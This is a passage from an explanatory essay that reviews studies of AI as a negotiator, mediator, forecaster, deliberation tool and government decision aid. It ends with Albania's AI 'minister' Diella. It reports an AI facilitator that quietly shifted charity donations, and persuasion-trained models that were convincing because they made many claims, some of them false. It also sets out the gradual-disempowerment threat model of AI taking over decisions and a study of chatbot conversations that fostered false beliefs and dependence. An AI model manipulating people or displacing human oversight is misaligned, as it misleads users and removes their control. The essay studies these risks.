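Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. On average, people in the AI condition rated their final agreement 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those without it. Timing probably explains much of the success. A buyer who urgently needs the address will hide this while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could demand more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can admit to being in a hurry, and the AI can add a quick handover that suits them both.

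The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and mostly added terms about payment dates, transfer fees and guarantees. It therefore removed ignorance but did not resolve the conflict, which the bargainers had already settled. In the river example, such an AI could improve the timetable once the two governments had agreed on a payment, but it would not get them to agree on one. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction, not profit, and acknowledge that some people may simply have liked the extra attention.

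Disputes are a harder test because the parties are angry and may have no deal to improve. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play a seller arguing over a basketball shirt with a customer played by an AI.

| Mediator | Disputes that ended without a deal |
|---|---|
| AI | 26 of 55 (47%) |
| None | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Untrained person | 29 of 50 (58%) |

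These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The AI did reduce the sellers' negative emotions, and it suggested trade-offs 38% of the times it could, compared with 7% for the human mediators. There was weaker evidence that it helped the two sides gain more in total when they cared about different things. But the customer cared most about getting a refund, and sellers on average cared most about not giving one. A mediator can propose an apology or a retracted review in exchange, but the dispute remains if neither side values those enough.

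### A facilitator that changed the result but not the agreement

The clearest negative result also comes from Google DeepMind. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide money among charities. The groups' decisions determined how the researchers donated $7,200. Groups had five minutes to talk in each round. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, some discussions had an AI facilitator and others had none.

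The AI did not significantly increase agreement. This may be partly because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having the AI. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before.

The AI also changed where the money went. With one type of facilitator, the share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without AI. The transcripts suggest that the facilitator made unusual proposals seem more acceptable by repeating them in its summaries. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figure. But the result shows how a mediator with no apparent agenda can alter a decision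 unnoticed, even while people report more trust in the process.

### Forecasts and inspections

AI can also improve the information that negotiators use. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had 991 people forecast events with AI's help. Those who used a strong model were 24 to 28% more accurate than those who used a weaker one that gave no numerical forecasts. This was true even when the researchers told the strong model to be overconfident and careless about base rates (how often similar events happen). People may therefore benefit from a flawed assistant, though they may not be able to tell it from a good one.

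AI systems are also good forecasters on their own. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had an average error score of 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, compared with 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better). If the trend continued, AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. These results don't show that rival governments would trust the same forecast, or that trusting it would make them more willing to compromise. For example, two countries that both correctly expect a drought may fight harder over a river they share.

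Methane is a real-world test of AI monitoring. The gas causes much of today's warming, and companies can often stop large leaks from oil and gas sites cheaply. *AI for operational methane emitter monitoring from space* (Vaughan et al., 2024) describes a system that searches satellite images for leaks on behalf of the UN Environment Programme. In six months it made 457 detections in 22 countries, and the UN used 62 of them to formally notify governments and others. But in 2025 the UN reported that governments and companies had responded to only 12% of its methane alerts, up from 1% a year earlier.

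The methane system solves much of the problem of knowledge, but on its own it gives nobody a reason to act. It could support trust if countries signed a treaty with penalties for leaks. Checking compliance with an arms treaty would be harder, because governments try to hide weapons, whereas satellites can detect methane plumes. The AI auditor that Forethought proposes for data centres is still a design, so there is no comparable evidence on whether rival governments would let one in.

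### From thousands of opinions to a decision

Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI could let far more people take part by summarising opinions, translating and moderating discussions, but that people should keep making the decisions.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, has tried part of this. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area shared about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. They used Polis, software that finds groups of people who vote alike and the ideas those groups agree on. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit then sorted the results into 12 topics. Volunteers used these results and their own ideas to write the BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which they presented to the county government that April.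 The plan recommends nine priorities, including more childcare, better land use planning and a developed riverfront. The county can ignore these recommendations, and few people would oppose most of them.

Summaries can also hide disagreement. Micah Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could reduce those 200 to a vague line about "community impact". He thinks the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but that public bodies lack the staff, rules and authority to use them well.

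Governments also ignore advice that people produce without AI. In February 2024, a German citizens' assembly on food policy delivered its proposals, including free school lunches. Two years later the government had carried out none of them, according to *I googled it first* (2026), an interview with two members. AI could have produced the same proposals faster, but that would not have made the government carry them out.

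None of the AI trials described here changed a law or a treaty. The closest to a binding result was the charity experiment, in which the AI affected where real money went. An older case from Taiwan is more encouraging. In 2015 its government used Polis in a public consultation about Uber, and the following year it included points on which people had agreed in new taxi rules. Polis only mapped opinions, while officials, taxi drivers and Uber did the negotiating. The government had also promised beforehand to take the results seriously, which the German parliament had not done for its assembly.

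### The same skill can divide people

An AI that can bring people together by changing their minds can also push them apart. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that, in an experiment where 1,983 people discussed politics with a chatbot, conversations that contradicted their expectations about the other side reduced hostility. Someone who wanted to increase hostility could give a chatbot the opposite instructions.

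*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that worked best also tended to make models less accurate, partly because a model that makes many factual claims is convincing even when some of them are false. An AI mediator rewarded only for producing agreement could also learn to win people over with many factual claims, some of them false.

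It is hard to tell helpful influence from manipulation by looking at how far opinions move. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing the changes in opinion that an AI causes with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions competing experts and discusses the issue in small groups. If an AI moved people in the same direction as such a poll, that would be some evidence that it had informed them. The test works only for questions on which a good deliberative poll already exists, and it would not detect an AI mediator that informed people accurately about most issues but misled them about the one its owner cared about.

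## Whether expecting an AI solution weakens human effort

AI could affect cooperation before it invents or mediates anything, if people do less because they expect it to solve the problem later. Researchers can test for this effect, which critics of the substitution view often treat as obvious. They can tell a randomly chosen half of a group that a technology will probably solve a problem, then ask everyone about a costly measure such as a carbon tax. If expecting a solution weakens effort, that half should support the tax less than the other half does.

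The choice has to be random because people who already dislike carbon taxes may seek out hopeful stories about technology. A simple survey could then show a link between hope and inaction even if hope had changed nobody's mind.

Equal or higher support among people who heard about the technology would count against the claim if the study was large enough. Suppose 60% of people support a tax and a hopeful message lowers this to 55%. With 100 people in each group, chance alone produces a gap of seven points or more nearly a third of the time, so the study would probably miss the effect. A study with 10,000 people in each group would almost certainly detect it.

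Lower support for a measure can be reasonable, however. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion of damage. A 10% chance that a new technology will prevent the damage anyway reduces the measure's expected benefit to $10.8 billion, which is still more than it costs. A 20% chance reduces the benefit to $9.6 billion, which is less than the cost. An experiment can therefore show that hope lowers support without showing whether the hope was reasonable.

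### Experiments on AI

In the nearest direct test, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and carbon emissions by up to 90% if governments also adopted efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read nothing.

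The good news made people much more optimistic that AI would help the environment. On a scale from −100 to +100, their average was about 20 points higher than the control group's 9. Their support for stricter regulation was only about 4 points lower than the control group's average of 42. If the message had no effect, chance would still produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. One version of the message, which cited a news article instead of a scientific study, lowered support by 6 points, and that result did meet the threshold. The paper's abstract reports lower support for regulation without this qualification.

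The question also covered only environmental regulation of AI companies, not climate policy in general. Someone who learns that AI saves energy might reasonably want fewer environmental rules for the companies that make it and still want a carbon tax. Nor was the message that AI would solve the problem by itself, since the largest savings it described depended on policy.

The same message raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points. Reading it therefore made people more willing to spend public money, at least on the technology it described. If attitudes to climate policy follow the same pattern, hope for AI might lead voters to prefer subsidies to rules, which is different from wanting the government to do nothing.

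Experiments have also tested O'Sullivan's complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI does today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, read about AI's benefits, or read no headlines.

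Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in their largest experiment. People in all groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly reports that, in public debate, attention to immediate AI problems had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

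These findings weaken the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that one worry must displace another. But a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose between issues, which a survey respondent does not. Fear of AI is also different from hope in it. Hoes and Gilardi did collect data closer to the rescue claim, since some participants read about AI's benefits and some answered questions about the importance of other social issues. They do not report in their article whether reading about the benefits affected those answers.

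### Geoengineering as a comparison

Researchers have studied moral hazard much more thoroughly for two other proposed remedies for climate change. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example by spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. Carbon removal would take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. The concern about moral hazard is that even discussing these remedies will weaken support for cutting emissions.

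Solar geoengineering is an imperfect comparison for AI. It would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so even scientists who study it generally want emissions cuts as well. AI might make those cuts cheaper, in which case people could both hope for AI and support cuts. Spraying sulphur dioxide into the sky also sounds more alarming than an AI solution such as a better battery. Carbon removal is a closer parallel in this respect, because it sounds more like cleaning up. Few people know much about geoengineering, but many use AI every day and already have opinions about it.

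Some experiments found the predicted fall in support. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, gave 984 American adults information about carbon removal. Some kinds of information made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported climate policies less. This indirect effect does not prove that total support fell, because the same information could have raised support in other ways. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that reading about geoengineering could reduce support for mitigation among both conservatives and other Americans, depending on how it was described.

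Other experiments found increased support for climate action. Todd Cherry and colleagues found in 2021 that information about solar geoengineering increased Americans' support for a national carbon tax, as cited in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024). In an earlier German experiment, similar information made people more willing to pay to offset emissions. This may be because people take climate change more seriously when they learn that scientists are considering something so drastic.

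*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) points out that the main analyses in both of these studies adjusted for answers people gave after reading the information. If the information changed those answers, the adjustment could create a false effect or hide a real one.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo designed their experiment to avoid several such problems. Their 2,284 American participants read short texts on three topics, so they could not tell that the study was about climate change. One group's texts included solar geoengineering, another's included ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third's did not mention the climate. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or another charity.

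| | No climate text | Text on cutting emissions | Text on geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering group and the group with no climate text was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity, but not a change of one or two points.

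The last row of the table suggests that hopeful news about a technology could weaken effort indirectly, by taking the place of news that would have encouraged people to act. People who read about geoengineering were about as willing to cut their own emissions as people who read nothing about the climate, but less willing than people who read about ordinary ways of cutting them. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo do not count this difference as moral hazard, and they had not planned the comparison in advance. A newspaper that runs a story about AI and fusion instead of one about insulating homes might similarly weaken effort, even if the fusion story discouraged nobody.

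### What 340,000 Facebook users did

Merk and Wagner ran the largest test, reported in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. They paid for Facebook advertisements by a large American environmental group, and about 340,000 users saw one of them. Merk and Wagner then counted how many liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

In the first experiment, messages that presented solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy did about as well as similar messages about clean technology. The newsletter experiment was less reassuring. The table shows the share of users who signed up.

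| Message | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help us cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Don't let carbon removal distract from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Help us explore carbon removal, which avoids the need for cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Don't let solar geoengineering distract from cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Help us explore solar geoengineering, which avoids the need for cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

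Among liberals, every message that mentioned carbon removal or geoengineering attracted far fewer sign-ups than messages about emissions alone. Merk and Wagner describe this as crowding out. But hope that technology would solve the problem probably wasn't the cause, because sign-ups fell about as much when the message warned people not to be distracted as when it told them that emissions cuts were unnecessary. Other possible explanations are that the messages about emissions alone were shorter and simpler, and that supporters of an environmental group may not want to join its work on geoengineering. When the same messages asked for likes instead of sign-ups, most of the differences were small, and some went the other way.

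Later work on carbon removal also gave less cause for concern than the 2017 experiment. In 2022, four members of the 2017 team, including Campbell-Arvai and Raimi, found that discussing carbon removal did not reduce support for climate policy, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

### Optimistic and balanced messages

The wording of the messages may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering* reports that support fell in the experiment by Raimi and colleagues when a very optimistic text suggested that people would not have to do much more about emissions, but not when the text was more moderate. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo interpret the same experiment as showing that support fell under every description, though by varying amounts. Wagner told Anthropocene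 Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) that extreme enough messages can produce moral hazard or its opposite, but that "sensible descriptions" produce neither.

*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering* suggests that a sober description might do no harm. In April 2024 its researchers gave 2,509 US residents information about solar geoengineering, about cutting emissions, about both or about neither. The geoengineering text described risks as well as benefits. Average support for eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards, did not change significantly.

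However, people who read the geoengineering text became less confident that technology could solve global warming within 50 years without large emissions cuts, probably because geoengineering sounded like a risky and incomplete solution. They also became more worried that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technology.

This makes it harder to apply the reassuring results to AI. A message that leaves people with less hope cannot make them neglect a problem out of hope. When Hassabis calls AI the cavalry, or Altman promises abundance in the 2030s, they are trying to make people more hopeful. Their promises resemble the very optimistic text more than the balanced ones. An honest account of what AI might do for the climate, including AI's electricity use and the chance of failure, would probably have little effect on support for a carbon tax.

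### Politicians, companies and arguments for delay

A government that keeps its coal plants open for five more years because it expects fusion power could do more damage than thousands of voters who become slightly less supportive of a carbon tax. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledge that their results may not apply to decision-makers. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want.

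Officials may also misjudge how the public will respond. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Andrews, Delton and Kline had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster, with one player in each group acting as policymaker. Ordinary players did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but policymakers tended to expect them to, and this discouraged the policymakers from using it. Fear of moral hazard can therefore be harmful in itself. A ministry that kept quiet about a useful AI tool because it expected voters to relax could make the same mistake.

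Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied arguments for delaying climate policy. In 2020, William Lamb and colleagues described twelve "discourses of climate delay", which accept that climate change is real but justify doing little about it. They include the claims that other countries should act first and that technology will solve the problem. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, note that interest groups can use such arguments to play down the need for ambitious policy. For example, a sincere engineer and an oil company's lobbyist might both predict that AI will make clean energy cheap, but only the lobbyist gains if a parliament then does nothing.

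In *Beyond denial*, Rhodes and Kulin (2026) measured how common such beliefs were among 1,580 Americans surveyed in May 2024. They report in DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* that most respondents expected innovation to play a central role in solving climate change. Contrary to the moral hazard claim, those respondents were more likely than others to support climate policies. Rhodes and Kulin suggest that these respondents may see public investment as a way to speed up new technology.

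The survey cannot show that optimism caused support for climate action, since people who care about the climate may pay more attention to clean technology. People can also expect innovation to play a central role without expecting it to make other efforts unnecessary. But the survey found less support for climate action among people who wanted only voluntary measures and subsidies, with no taxes or bans. If hopeful news about AI makes people prefer subsidies to rules, as the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues tentatively suggests, it could weaken climate policy without reducing concern about the climate.

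Legislators often hear excuses for delaying climate action that don't involve AI. *State-level climate obstruction and discourses of climate delay* (2025) examined transcripts of public hearings on two Arizona energy bills from 2020 and 2022. Utility representatives and their allies most often argued that climate measures would do harm. A politician who wants to delay can use arguments like this instead of pointing to a future AI solution.

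A clear case of institutional moral hazard would be a government or company that weakened a climate target and gave expected AI inventions as the reason. None of these studies documents such a case, but none was designed to look for one. Schmidt's preference for betting on AI comes close, although he no longer ran Google when he expressed it and had no target to weaken.

AI's demand for electricity puts separate pressure on climate policy. President Trump's April 2025 order supporting coal cited the power that AI data centres would need. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2024 that the growth of AI had made the company's 2030 climate goal much harder to reach, though Microsoft kept the goal at the time. Neither case is an example of moral hazard, because neither depends on the hope that AI will later repair the damage.

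Governments can hope for a technology without relying on it. Sweden aims for net zero emissions by 2045, but emissions within the country must by then be at least 85 percent below their 1990 level. Carbon removal and other extra measures can cover only the remainder. A government could similarly fund AI research into fusion without counting unbuilt reactors towards its emissions target.

### How far the prediction holds

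The prediction holds best for messages that tell people a technology will spare them the effort. When people received balanced information, the larger and more careful experiments found little or no loss of support. This is good evidence against the claim that merely discussing a technological remedy makes people neglect the problem. The evidence about AI is much more limited, because neither of the AI experiments reported how hope for AI affects support for measures such as a carbon tax.

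A better test would show some people an AI executive's actual promises about energy, show others a balanced account of the same technology, and show a third group nothing, then ask everyone whether they support a carbon tax. It should include legislators and officials as well as voters. Even a small effect could matter. If 51% of voters supported a carbon tax, an advertising campaign about AI and fusion could defeat it by changing the minds of two voters in a hundred.

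## Whether AI assistance turns into AI control of decisions

People could keep working on their common problems and still lose control of them if the AI that helps them gradually comes to make the decisions. Suppose a benefits office buys software that recommends which claims to pay. At first, officials read every file and overrule the software in one case out of ten. Managers see how long those cases take and double each official's caseload. Five years later, the officials accept nearly all of the software's recommendations, the most experienced have retired, and nobody left could run the office without the software. It now decides which claims to pay, although no minister or voter chose to give it that role.

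AI assistance turning into control is the main threat to the support view, which relies on people continuing to make the decisions. This can happen in one office through ordinary habits and budgets, and some researchers fear it could happen to whole societies.

### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described such a process and called it gradual disempowerment. They start from the question of why institutions serve people at all. Kulveit's later essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* answers that institutions do so mostly because people are useful to them. The argument runs:

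1. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight, officials to carry out its orders and a public that cooperates. Even a selfish ruler therefore has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content.
2. AI starts to do this work better or more cheaply, and each replacement makes sense on its own.
3. The government comes to depend more on AI companies for revenue and less on workers, so strikes and protests cost it less.
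4. Its reasons to serve people weaken.
5. Competition punishes anyone who holds back. A company that keeps human managers loses customers to one that does not, and a country that keeps human officers fears a faster enemy.
6. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that need few workers can lobby for laws that suit them, while news and entertainment made by AI can make the new arrangement seem normal.

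*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a scenario that ends in an effective state run by AI, without democratic participation. No AI has to rebel or deceive anyone for this to happen.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a government raises $70 of every $100 from taxes on wages. A strike that halves wages would cost it $35. If taxes on wages supplied only $10, the same strike would cost it $5. People would still have their votes, but they would have less to bargain with if the government cancelled an election.

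Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Countries with accountable institutions may therefore keep them after the government stops depending on taxpayers. Norway's government still needs police officers and soldiers, though, who could refuse to enforce an illegal order, and AI could remove that protection too.

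### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the income workers lose would go to the people who own companies and data centres, and that governments could tax it. He expects power to concentrate among a few people, but sees no convincing reason why presidents and heads of AI companies would also lose control unless their AI was misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

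Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, which would have to keep protecting people even as its reasons for doing so weakened. He added that formal power can outlast real power, as in Britain, where the tax authority collects money in the king's name but the king does not decide how to spend it. Other readers pointed out that English kings lost much of their power through rebellion and civil war rather than a gradual, peaceful change, though the example still shows that a title is poor evidence of control.

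In his essay, Kulveit complains that people answer each part of the argument by pointing to a different institution. They expect the state to distribute the wealth, democratic culture to restrain the state, and economic or political measures to protect the culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three institutions would come to depend less on people at the same time.

This disagreement matters less for self-government than it first appears, because if a few owners and officials controlled everything, as Davidson fears, nearly everyone else would still have lost self-government.

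Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Whether good results would make such rule legitimate is a separate question. He also expects a slow process to leave people time to respond with AI's help. Kulveit answers that companies and governments already changed by weaker AI would build that AI, so it might serve them instead of the public. That risk is a reason to act early, but it does not show that a later response would fail.

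Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as people noticing what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. He thinks merely expecting very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before it arrives. If he is right, a smooth loss of human power is less likely, but the future is not much safer. Resistance would also work best while employers and governments still needed the people resisting.

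*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to recover it. By this standard, the imaginary benefits office has a serious problem that it could still fix by hiring and training staff. A country whose army, police and tax system all ran without people could not fix its problem this way.

Two members of the original team, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later helped look for early signs of disempowerment in individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of this kind. In some, people sent messages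 the AI had written for them and later regretted it.

Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk above average. A company that trained its AI to please users could therefore encourage dependence without intending to. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The risk was mostly in personal matters such as relationships, so the findings are only indirect evidence about government.

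### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

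| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers had invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a hospital would tolerate. The experiment therefore measures how strongly bad advice can mislead doctors, but provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

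Training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep people from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI could choose whether to consult an AI model. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the control group scored 84.9%, and doctors whose AI made errors scored 14 percentage points lower. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, which is worrying for complicated policy questions.

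Experiments on officials are more encouraging. In a study published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had recently wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and the scandal may have made the civil servants unusually wary. People can also trust human experts too much, so equal trust doesn't prove that the civil servants checked the advice carefully.

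Evidence from hospitals is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's help in preparing consultations. A program that compared their notes with other doctors' notes could tell the two groups apart little better than chance, so the doctors had probably not copied the AI's conclusions. It is less clear how they would have handled a seriously wrong report from the chatbot.

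Trust can also grow with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that only gives advice gains control as its user stops questioning it, and that the AI's answers affect how quickly this happens. Suppose an official checks 90% of the answers in the first month and 10% a year later, and every check catches any error. The share of errors that get through would rise from 10% to 90% even if the software had not changed, so a safety test before launch would miss the increase.

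### Losing the skill to disagree

An official who wants to overrule a machine has to know how to do the work. The best-known evidence that such skill fades comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 doctors whose clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

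A newer trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after losing it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but after they lost it, their statistically adjusted results were not clearly better or worse than before they used it.

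The Norwegian result does not rule out harm, since it is compatible with a fall to roughly 23% among experienced doctors. The doctors also averaged only 134 colonoscopies each with AI, whereas a civil servant might use an AI assistant every day for ten years, and a new recruit might never learn to work without one.

Some skills may also fade faster than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but without the usual automation, many had trouble keeping track of the plane's position and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, officials who rely on AI might still fill in forms correctly but have trouble noticing when a recommendation makes no sense.

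### Approval that checks very little

Human approval can become a formality even without AI. In Los Angeles, court attorneys review up to 30,000 requests a year from debt collectors for default judgments, which are wins granted because the other side never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attorney spends four minutes on a case and must check more than a dozen requirements. The files average about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page. Of 188 cases that the court had approved, 4% had defects serious enough that the debt collector should not have won, and 10% had another type of error that should have reduced the amount owed.

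Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and points to the relevant lines in the file. They tested it on 66 law students, who were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with its help. The research assistants who audited the cases needed about 14 minutes for each one, so even if AI saved a quarter of that time, a full review would take more than ten minutes. Attorneys with only four minutes would have to trust many of the recommendations, although the assistant could direct them to the most suspicious parts of a file. The assistant has not yet been tested with court staff under that time limit.

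Officials may have the power to overrule software but rarely use it, as happened in Poland. In 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The program may sometimes have been right, but a rate that low suggests that staff seldom questioned it. Other institutions were still able to stop its use. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the legal basis for the system in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year.

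### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he assigned it to oversee all public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. He promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", because Diella could not take bribes or favour friends.

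Diella was not legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, which is open only to adult citizens. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, which had no legal power of its own to award a contract.

Diella's actual work was also more modest. It had begun in January 2025 as a chatbot and mainly helped citizens apply for government services online, according to a New York Times report relayed by Alfapress. That may have done some good, since people used to pay bribes for documents and appointments.

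The agency that built Diella soon faced a corruption case. In December 2025, anti-corruption investigators obtained measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). Sula calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement (*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, 2026). That claim goes further than the charges, which do not by themselves show that anyone created Diella to hide a crime.

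The people and institutions behind the system also had to answer for it when the actress Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice, asking for €1 million in damages. DW reports that the defendants were the Council of Ministers, the agency, a private company that helped make the avatar, and Rama.

More than a year after the announcement, Diella still did not run procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported in October 2026 that the economy minister expected AI to be used in procurement that autumn, but *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gave a target date a year later. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the same agency, reports that Rama then said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would gather companies' records from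 more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second assistant, "Gjoni", would join it. The government now says that people will make the decisions.

Rama also said that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. If his figures are right, Albania made most of this progress through ordinary reforms, before Diella evaluated any tenders.

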